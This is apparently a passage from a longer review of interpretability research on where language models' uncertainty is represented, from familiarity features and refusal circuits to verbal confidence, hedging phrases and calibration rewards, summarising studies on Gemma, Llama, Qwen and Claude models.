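A model could detect more of its own errors by comparing its answers with related facts, or merely by registering how familiar a name is. To find out which happens, researchers have searched models' activations for the source of their confidence. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by what they measure: the updates that components write to the residual stream, the activations, the token probabilities, or the meanings of sampled answers. These measurements can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a small model kept giving the same wrong answer to a mathematics question. The consistency of its answers suggested little uncertainty, but its activation lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

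### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

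They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last token of each name into features. Each feature got a score:

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. The team ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types to find ones that work for any kind of entity. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One responds to known entities such as "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

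These features came from the base model, but they also affect the instruction-tuned version, which Google had trained to decline some questions. The team asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while adding a feature's direction d to the activation x:

x′ = x + αd

Steering with the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. When the team altered the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction, the model refused much less often. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

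The directions also changed how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in later layers carry an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known names, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

The features might track how many facts the model can recall about a name, or only how common the name is. The team's definition of "known" counts recallable facts, which in graph terms are edges leaving a node, but a model can usually recall more facts about names that it saw more often. Models certainly represent something like how common a name is. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports that a linear probe can detect whether a name occurred in a model's training data, with over 90% accuracy for models above 2 billion parameters.

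### Steering at natural strength

Ferrando and colleagues used a steering strength α of about twice the length of the activation. An edit that large could change the model's behaviour through a mechanism it never normally uses. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) therefore tested the same features at values that occur on ordinary prompts.

They matched each question about an unknown entity with one about a known entity, then copied the feature's value from the first into the second. Their measure is the share of the natural difference in abstention that this reproduces:

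share = (abstention after copying − abstention on known entities) / (abstention on unknown entities − abstention on known entities)

Suppose a model abstains on 10% of questions about known entities and 60% of questions about unknown ones. If copying raises the 10% to 15%, its share of the gap is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. The share was small for both published features. The unknown-entity feature raised abstention noticeably only when Che and Li pushed it beyond its natural range. The test can detect real effects, since a direction for refusing instructions did have an effect at natural values.

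The known-entity feature failed a second test. The model answered more accurately when a prompt used an entity's common name than when it used a rare alias, but copying the feature's value from the common name to the alias did not recover the lost accuracy.

Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting this signal had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, removing it had the stronger effect. Redundancy can produce a pattern like Llama's, because removing one of several copies of the same information changes little. Familiarity does seem to affect whether models answer, but the published features account for only a small part of that behavior.

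### Refusal by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of him. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

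The default apparently comes from tuning. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, the same model wrote "Pickleball".

Most of their interventions supported this account. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made the model name a sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push the features well above their normal activations, and concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's results for Gemma show why this caveat matters. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artifacts.

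One of the model's errors helps clarify what the signal responds to. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one.

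| Question | Name recognised? | Known-answer features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | Active | Right answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Some active, but more weakly | Wrong answer |
| A paper by Josh Batson | No | Inactive | Declines |

Strongly suppressing the known-answer and known-entity features in the Karpathy question made the "can't answer" features more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. Recognising the name therefore seems to have switched off the refusal, even though the model did not know a paper by Karpathy.

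### A signal for the node

In a graph of facts, Karpathy would be a node with several edges but none to a paper, so a query for a paper would return nothing. The familiarity signal applies to the node, not to individual edges, so it can't reveal that this edge is missing.

In the completions that Ferrando and colleagues used to find their features, the activation at the name cannot depend on the relation, because the relation comes after the name and the model attends only to earlier text. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the activation at the name is the same as it would be if the sentence went on to ask for the year of release instead. In a question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", the relation comes first, so the activation at the name could in principle depend on it.

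Like the table of past success rates, such a signal can still score well on a mixed set of questions because it separates familiar people from unfamiliar ones, even though it can't distinguish right from wrong answers about equally familiar people.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) found that activations in Bielik, a family of Polish language models, distinguished real entities from made-up ones almost perfectly, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Separating right from wrong answers about real athletes was much harder. Simple measures of how spread out the activations were did no better at this than the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer. A trained probe reached 0.93, so the activations contained more than a yes-or-no signal for familiarity, though some of that score could come from differences in fame among the athletes.

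Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that predicts errors. They read it at the end of the question, so it can depend on the relation as well as the name. In an earlier Gemma model, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases about missing information, such as "reasons unknown". The feature is closer to a signal for a missing edge, but they did not test whether it changes with the relation when the name stays the same.

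### A real link with the wrong label

Some errors come from a real association rather than a gap in knowledge. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because he lived and worked there for many years. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with guesses that have little to do with the subject, such as "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a person unfamiliar to the model.

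They sorted the errors by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. An error was associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and unassociated otherwise. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B on 12,293 questions.

| | Right answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
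| Share for the least popular subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the most popular subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC for telling them from right answers | | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusal rate after training to refuse them | | 33% | 82% |

Existing detection methods therefore work well on guesses about obscure subjects and poorly on associated errors, which make up 29% of the errors about the most popular subjects. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. Some of the resemblance between associated errors and right answers comes from how they sorted the errors, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject about as much as right answers do. But altering the activations at the name and at the last token, a test not used for the sorting, also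 affected right answers and associated errors similarly.

In graph terms, Chicago is a neighbour of Obama, but along the wrong edge. A signal that measures the strength of the link but not its label would miss the error. The linear maps for different relations also overlapped, which suggests that models often fail to separate these labels clearly.

How often models guess depends partly on the relation. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested 15 relations with made-up subjects and found that how well a linear map captured a relation strongly predicted whether models would invent an object for it. For real subjects whose object the model had not learned, linearity also predicted whether the invented object would be of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace.

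One possible reason is that the map Ws + b gives an output for any subject s, and the constant b favours objects of the right type regardless of the subject. The paper offers no direct evidence of a cause. If the link is causal, the structure most like a labelled edge helps a model recall facts it has learned, but also makes it more likely to produce a false answer when it hasn't learned the fact.

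### Confidence formed just after the answer

A signal at the name or at the end of the question forms before there is an answer to assess. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model rates an answer it has already given. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without writing out any reasoning. The model answered 77.4% of 7,858 trivia questions correctly. Its ratings had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

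The model might work out its rating only when asked, or it might form one as it processes the answer and retrieve it later. To find out which, the team looked at the line break just after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, where the rating is due. The activation at the line break cannot depend on the instructions that follow it, so if changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have begun to assess its answer before being asked to.

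Kumaran and colleagues ran four kinds of test:

- Steering: They took the average activation for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance". Adding this difference at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25. At the colon, it was strongest in layers 30–35.
- Patching: They hid the answer from the model by replacing its tokens' embeddings with averages from other questions, which brought the rating down to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence.
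- Noising: They replaced the activation at the line break with an average over confident and unconfident answers. This partly disrupted the ratings.
- Swapping: They replaced the activation at the line break with one from a different question. One from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated answer, and one from a high-rated answer raised the rating of a low-rated answer. The shifts went beyond those from swaps between answers with similar ratings, so they were not just a result of disruption.

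The same changes at the token immediately after the line break had essentially no effect.

These edits added 6% or 15% of an activation's usual length, compared with about 200% in the edits by Ferrando and colleagues. The weaker setting kept the activations at the line break within their natural range of variation, while the stronger one moved their direction slightly outside it.

The team traced the route by blocking attention between positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, with the largest effect around layers 22–28. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30–36. Blocking attention from the colon directly to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control did. The information seems to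 pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon. In the longer prompt, blocking the link between the line break and the colon had no effect, probably because the information can also travel through the instruction tokens.

The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering was weaker. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping worked but noising at the line break did not. Information about confidence was spread through the written reasoning, especially near its end, so the model could probably draw on other copies. On a multiple-choice test, the swaps in Gemma produced a trend that was not statistically significant. The team regards retrieval from the line break as the main route in these settings, but not necessarily the only one. The team did not test whether rewording the prompt or telling the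 model to sound unsure would change the stored signal.

### More than token probability

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stored signal reflects a separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question, rather than just a summary of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities, including their average and minimum, explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the activation at the line break explained another 38%. Steering, patching and noising at the position that produces the first token of the answer had no effect on the ratings.

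The model's separate assessment of its confidence distinguished right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The extra 38% is variance in the model's stated confidence, and some of it may be unrelated to accuracy. All 50 answers used to derive the steering direction were right, including the 25 that the model rated "No chance".

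Assessing fit is closer to checking an edge than assessing familiarity is, because fit concerns a particular subject, relation and object. But it doesn't have to draw on any other facts. One strong association could lead a model to rate "Paris" as a good fit for "capital of France", or wrongly rate "Chicago" as a good fit for "Obama's birthplace". Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probability but not for how well known the people and places in the questions were, so some of what they call fit may be familiarity.

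### Uncertainty in the same layers as recall

If a model had a separate system for judging its own answers, such as one that checked them against a graph, damaging that system should affect the model's confidence but not its recall. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for this separation in eight Llama and Gemma models, using five sets of questions.

For each question, they sampled 32 answers and calculated the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the last layer's activation at the end of the question, and used the probe's output p as the measure of confidence.

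In one experiment, they blanked out the subject's name, then restored activations from the intact run one location at a time. If recall and confidence use the same parts of the network, each restoration should bring both back by the same proportion:

(m_restored − m_blank) / (m_intact − m_blank) = (p_restored − p_blank) / (p_intact − p_blank)

where m is the probability of the right answer. Suppose blanking the name lowers m from 0.8 to 0.2 and p from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring one activation brings p halfway back, to 0.6, then m should return to 0.5. On a sample of 100 questions, leaving out those where m was very low from the start, this rule explained more than 60% of the variance in m in most cases.

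In a second experiment, the team switched off whole attention or MLP blocks. Changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. In the median case, they explained a third of the variance. Switching off random groups of blocks gave a similar result in all but one case.

Some questions that contained their own answer were exceptions. For example, when the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but made the model less likely to answer "Google".

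Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty arises largely in the same parts of the network as its answers. Their design makes some overlap inevitable, because the probe reads the same activation that the output head uses to produce the first token of the answer. They also warn that switching off a block can impair the model's general language ability, which would lower accuracy and could disturb the probe.

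Teplica and colleagues measured how well a probe can predict success before the model answers. Their result is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that confidence ratings depend on activations after the answer, because a model may not use the information available to the probe when it states its confidence.

The overlap is also weak evidence about how facts are related. A single block can contribute to many thousands of facts, and the experiments would give much the same result whether those facts formed a connected graph or a list of separate associations.

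### An experiment that would tell

To show that a confidence signal uses relations, researchers would have to change how facts are related without changing how familiar the names are. They could do this with invented companies. Most of the training data would teach the model that companies usually have their headquarters in the country where they are registered. For the test companies, there would be two versions of the data:

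| Version | Headquarters | Registered in | Exports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lyon | France | Norway |
| B | Lyon | Norway | France |

Each company's name would occur equally often with "Lyon", "France" and "Norway" in both versions. Only two edge labels would differ, so the registration would support Lyon in version A and count against it in version B. After training one model on each version, the researchers would ask for the headquarters and measure the signals at the name, at the end of the question and just after the answer. They would then disable the registration fact and measure the signals again.

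| If confidence depends on | Confidence in "Lyon" | After disabling the registration fact |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with the company | Same in both versions | No change |
| The link between company and answer | Same in both versions | No change |
| Fit with related facts | Higher in version A | The difference shrinks or disappears |

A difference between the versions would not be enough to show that the model checks its answer against related facts, because the conflicting registration might lower its confidence simply by making it worse at recalling "Lyon". The researchers would therefore have to compare companies for which the two models give "Lyon" the same probability. To test whether the model uses the signal, they could also take two companies in the same model, one whose registration fits its headquarters and one whose registration doesn't, and swap their activations just after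 the answer. The swap uses natural values, so it would avoid the problem that Che and Li found with strong steering.

The same test would be harder to run on a large pretrained model. Nobody controls how often its training text mentions each company, and disabling a fact for one task can leave another record of it in place.

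## How internal confidence becomes hedging in words

A model's activations often contain good information about whether its answer is right, but little of that information may reach the user. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, measured the gap in Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model. It answered 57.2% of 1,000 trivia questions correctly and stated a percentage with each answer. In 97.7% of cases the percentage was at or near the maximum. Other signals from the same model separated its right and wrong answers much better:

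| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty about the first token of the answer | 0.70 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 0.84 |

The last figure is the best of six combinations of layer and token position, but even the worst, at 0.62, beat the stated percentage.

### Forecasts on the wrong scale

In a milder form of the gap, a model's stated probabilities can rank its answers sensibly but still be too high. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles in its prompt. It ends each forecast with a probability that the forecast is right. It was right 70% of the time when it stated about 0.93, and 44% of the time when it stated about 0.75.

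The team trained a probe on activations from the model's written reasoning to predict whether the forecast would be right. They did the same for two general-purpose GLM models.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

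In the first row, the probe was better calibrated but no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. Rescaling the stated probabilities could close that gap in calibration without access to the activations. The GLM probes also ranked forecasts better. When the team excluded cases where the written reasoning had already mentioned an answer or a probability, the advantage was clearly above zero only for GLM-4.5-Air.

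A probe also has an unfair advantage in calibration. It is trained on thousands of forecasts labelled right or wrong, so it can learn the model's success rate, which the model was not given. The forecasts also depend heavily on the articles. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86–94% of the time when the articles contained the answer and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. The results are therefore better evidence of how models report confidence than of how they store facts.

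A larger version of the forecaster stated almost the same probabilities when the team made it answer without reasoning first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two sets on the main test. Its stated confidence was evidently not a summary of its written reasoning.

### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

If a model's activations predict its accuracy, its stated confidence could in principle draw on the same signal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) tests whether it does, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on questions about mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

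One prompt asked only for an answer, and another asked only how confident the model was that it could answer correctly. The team also measured how often the model was right in 50 attempts at each question. They then trained one linear probe to predict this success rate and another to predict the stated confidence. In Qwen2.5 7B, the first probe's output correlated with the success rate at 0.80. But the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer.

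Unrelated directions in such a large space are nearly at right angles anyway, so the result is evidence that a link is missing, not that something blocks it. Two probes can also point in different directions while using overlapping information. To check for overlap, the team removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy. The confidence probe kept 96–99% of its predictive power, and in the reverse test the accuracy probe kept 72–96%.

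The relationship between the two directions changed with the prompt. For this comparison, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average activations, such as those for high and low stated confidence. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the directions had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, which they call "reasoning contamination". However, their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, so the written solution cannot have caused the reversal, although preparing to solve the problem might have.

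The team could also change the model's stated confidence by steering its activations. They used 11 versions of the confidence prompt, some with instructions to be very cautious. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence. Adding the resulting direction raised Mistral's average confidence on mathematics questions from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%.

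To improve calibration, they used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of success on each question, then chose the steering strength that should make the model state that number. The table gives the ECE on mathematics questions.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
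| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar summarise this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their own figures have a wider range. They conclude that poor verbal calibration is a failure of read-out, not a lack of knowledge. The experiment is better evidence that the model has the knowledge than that read-out fails. Steering makes the model state the probe's estimate, which a developer could print next to the answer instead. The estimate must come from information in the activations, but the model may never have had a working mechanism for putting that information into words.

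### Circuits that raise stated confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components that raise stated confidence. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B on two sets of factual questions (PopQA and NQ-Open) and one set of multiple-choice questions (MMLU). Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

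To trace the rating, the team needed a quantity that varies smoothly. They used the scores that the output head gives to candidate ratings:

L = average score of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average score of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}

A high L means the model is about to state high confidence. The team took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer in the prompt with the correct one, leaving everything else unchanged. They focused on cases where this lowered L sharply, and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the drop.

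A small set of MLP blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of it. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74–79% of L on the two factual sets. Each model used largely the same components on all three sets of questions.

The team then altered the ten most important components, either replacing their outputs with an average or steering them away from the high-confidence direction. They measured calibration on every question, including those the model had answered correctly.

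| Model | Questions | ECE before | Lowest ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

The same method cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. But ordinary rescaling of the stated numbers, fitted on labelled answers, did better for Llama on PopQA, with an ECE of 0.008.

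Confidence ratings can become less useful even as ECE improves. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), penalises poor discrimination as well as poor calibration. When the team increased the steering strength for Llama on PopQA from 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but the Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were the same at both settings, so the stronger one probably improved calibration by making the ratings more alike.

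A further experiment clarifies what these components respond to. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The team replaced this with each of four alternatives, and did the same for other questions:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in L |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Another wording of the true answer | political leader | −8.24 |
| A plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
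| An unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

All four lowered confidence by about the same amount, so the components raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it is true. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that stated confidence is largely insensitive to correctness. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the test used only questions the model got wrong. A model that identifies Feilden as an architect should doubt "politician" and "priest" equally, even if one of them is correct.

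The team also used the same questions to trace the circuit that retrieves the answer. Only three of that circuit's ten most important components were among the top ten for stated confidence. Teplica and colleagues had found that a probe's estimate of success depended largely on the same parts of the network as recall. The two results fit together if the information that could predict success arises during recall while other components largely determine the number the model states.

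### Phrases instead of percentages

Few people ask a chatbot for a percentage. They read answers with phrases such as "probably", "I think" or "I'm not sure", and researchers have to turn these phrases into numbers before they can test how well calibrated the phrases are.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) used human judgements to measure how confident a sentence sounds. Four leading models wrote answers at five levels of certainty, from "He was 20" to a refusal. Crowd workers rated the confidence of 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, and the team used the ratings to train a small network to score any hedged sentence. On sentences left out of training, the network's typical error was about 7 points, compared with 17 for an earlier method in which GPT-5 did the rating.

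The test made putting confidence into words look easier than it is, because Tao and colleagues discarded ratings far from the average for each level and kept only about a quarter of the 50,000 they had collected. Readers disagree about what hedges mean. The team notes that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable for "I believe the answer is apple", and a phrase that readers interpret so differently can't be calibrated for all of them.

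They then compared three ways of getting confidence from a model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions: its default wording, its wording when told to hedge if unsure, and a stated percentage. They counted refusals as zero confidence when calculating AUROC and excluded them when calculating ECE.

| Model | AUROC, default | AUROC, told to hedge | AUROC, percentage | ECE, default | ECE, told to hedge | ECE, percentage |
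|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Adding one sentence of instruction improved Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination from weak to fairly good but barely changed GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better with percentages, while Claude Sonnet 4's percentages were no better than chance. Changing the format requested in the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so much of the difference must come from how the model turns its uncertainty into an answer.

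A model might also use phrases consistently but in its own way, for example writing "perhaps" whenever it is 80% confident. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests 13 models for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions. Liu and Cohan sampled several answers to each question and measured the model's confidence in a sentence as the share of samples that did not contradict it. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase. If "I think" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its average confidence is 0.7.

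Within one set of questions, these values were fairly stable and predicted the confidence of new sentences with an average error of 0.08–0.16, depending on the model. The error rose to 0.12–0.29 when the values came from a different set of questions. For several models, the value of a phrase changed with the difficulty of the questions, so "probably" meant less confidence on a hard set than on an easy one.

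Within a set, different phrases had similar values. Most models ranked the phrases in a consistent order across sets, but often only because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models distinguish hedging from not hedging much more reliably than they distinguish "probably" from "possibly". Larger models used each phrase more consistently but differentiated less between phrases.

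Part of the problem may be what models have learned about the phrases themselves. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave models short controlled stories in which the strength of the evidence called for a particular kind of expression. The models' choices were often unreliable. Because the stories supplied the evidence, gaps in stored facts probably don't explain this.

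Models can also hedge often without conveying much. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes performed hesitancy from genuine signs of uncertainty. By its measure, performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in model-written texts (0.114) as in texts by human experts (0.057) or non-experts (0.058). Adding more hedges to such prose would not improve its calibration.

### Faithful uncertainty

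To score faithful uncertainty, Yona and colleagues measure the model's confidence in an assertion A in much the same way as Liu and Cohan do:

confidence(A) = 1 − share of sampled answers that contradict A

The decisiveness of a response is the probability that a reader would give to A from the wording alone. In practice another language model estimates it. Faithfulness is then

1 − average of | decisiveness(A) − confidence(A) |

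over the assertions in the response. If a model answers "Austin" six times out of ten and "Houston" four times, its confidence in Austin is 0.6. Suppose "It's Austin" has a decisiveness of 0.95 and "I think it's Austin" one of 0.65. The first response scores 0.65 for faithfulness and the second 0.95.

A model that was nearly always confident could score well by never hedging. To prevent this, the team averages faithfulness separately at each level of confidence and gives every level equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, and current leading models typically score 0.5–0.7. Those scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that sounded exactly 50% sure of everything would score about 0.75, even though its wording would not track its confidence at all.

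Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an achievable goal because it depends only on the model. A model with 0.6 confidence in an answer can hedge it correctly by expressing that confidence, whether or not the answer is true. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident on each of 100 questions, refusing them all would discard about 60 right answers. Hedging keeps those answers, though the user still has to find out which of the 100 are wrong.

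Teaching a model to put its internal confidence into words is hard. A training example that pairs a question with "I don't know" is right only for a model that doesn't know the answer, and what a model knows changes during training. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, which would have the same limits as any other familiarity signal.

### Errors that may be invisible from inside

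Faithful hedging can flag an error only if the model is uncertain about it. Yona and colleagues suspect that models are not uncertain about many of their errors, because they may lack the information to fully separate truth from error. Their main evidence is the range of published AUROC values for factual questions, 0.70–0.85. One study found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored only 0.68–0.72 on facts in biographies.

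In their simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting errors from 25% to 5% means withholding 52% of the right answers. Per 1,000 questions, that gives:

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
| Withhold the least confident | 360 | 50 | 590 |

The 5% is a share of all questions. Of the 410 answers the model still gives, about 12% are wrong. Based on the simulation's score distributions, reducing that to 5% would mean withholding about 97% of the right answers, although this estimate is sensitive to the distributions' exact shape. The share of right answers withheld falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

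The published range may understate what models contain, because these figures measure only what the models' outputs reveal. The 0.79 average comes from comparing sampled answers, and outside researchers can't read the activations of GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini, which may reveal more. The best probe on Gemma 3 4B reached 0.84, and the one Brzezinka trained on a Polish model reached 0.93 for answers about athletes, though some of that score may reflect how famous the athletes were.

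As further evidence, Yona and colleagues note that probes trained to detect true statements often work poorly on new kinds of statement, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which training a model to confess its violations worked for deliberate ones but did not carry over to factual errors, as one would expect if the model had no internal sign of those errors. They accept that better probes might find more, but doubt that a single representation of truth covers the whole range of obscure facts.

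The opposing view, that models mainly fail to put their internal confidence into words, fits some models very well. In Gemma 3 4B, the stated percentage has an AUROC of 0.55 and the probe 0.84, so the activations hold a lot of information that the stated percentage doesn't reflect. But the probe still falls short of 1.0, and better wording can't supply information that the activations lack. The two views explain different parts of the problem, and how much each explains depends on the type of error. When a model guesses about a person it doesn't know, there is usually a strong internal signal that it could report. Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on real associations look much like right answers, so a claim that Obama was born in Chicago may leave almost no such signal.

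### Rewarding honest numbers

Ordinary reinforcement learning on factual or mathematical questions rewards only right answers, so it gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. A proper scoring rule provides one. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let p be the stated confidence, and set the reward to

y − (p − y)²

If the answer has probability a of being right, the expected reward is

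a − a (1 − p)² − (1 − a) p²

which is highest at p = a. With a = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1.0 earns 0.20. At p = a the expected reward is a², so the model also still gains from choosing answers that are more likely to be right.

Sarfati and colleagues describe two methods based on this idea. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) adds a Brier-score term to the usual reward for correctness. DCPO trains the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens separately, because correctness and calibration can require conflicting changes to the weights.

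Qwen3 8B was trained with the DCPO recipe and tested on 580 attempts at competition mathematics problems. After rescaling with labelled data, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the 0.143 of a probe on its activations. The probe was still better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the best signal that didn't use activations. Even after training for calibration, the activations contained information about correctness that the outputs did not convey. Mathematics is a favourable case because the model can check its steps, whereas it has no steps to check when recalling a person's birthday.

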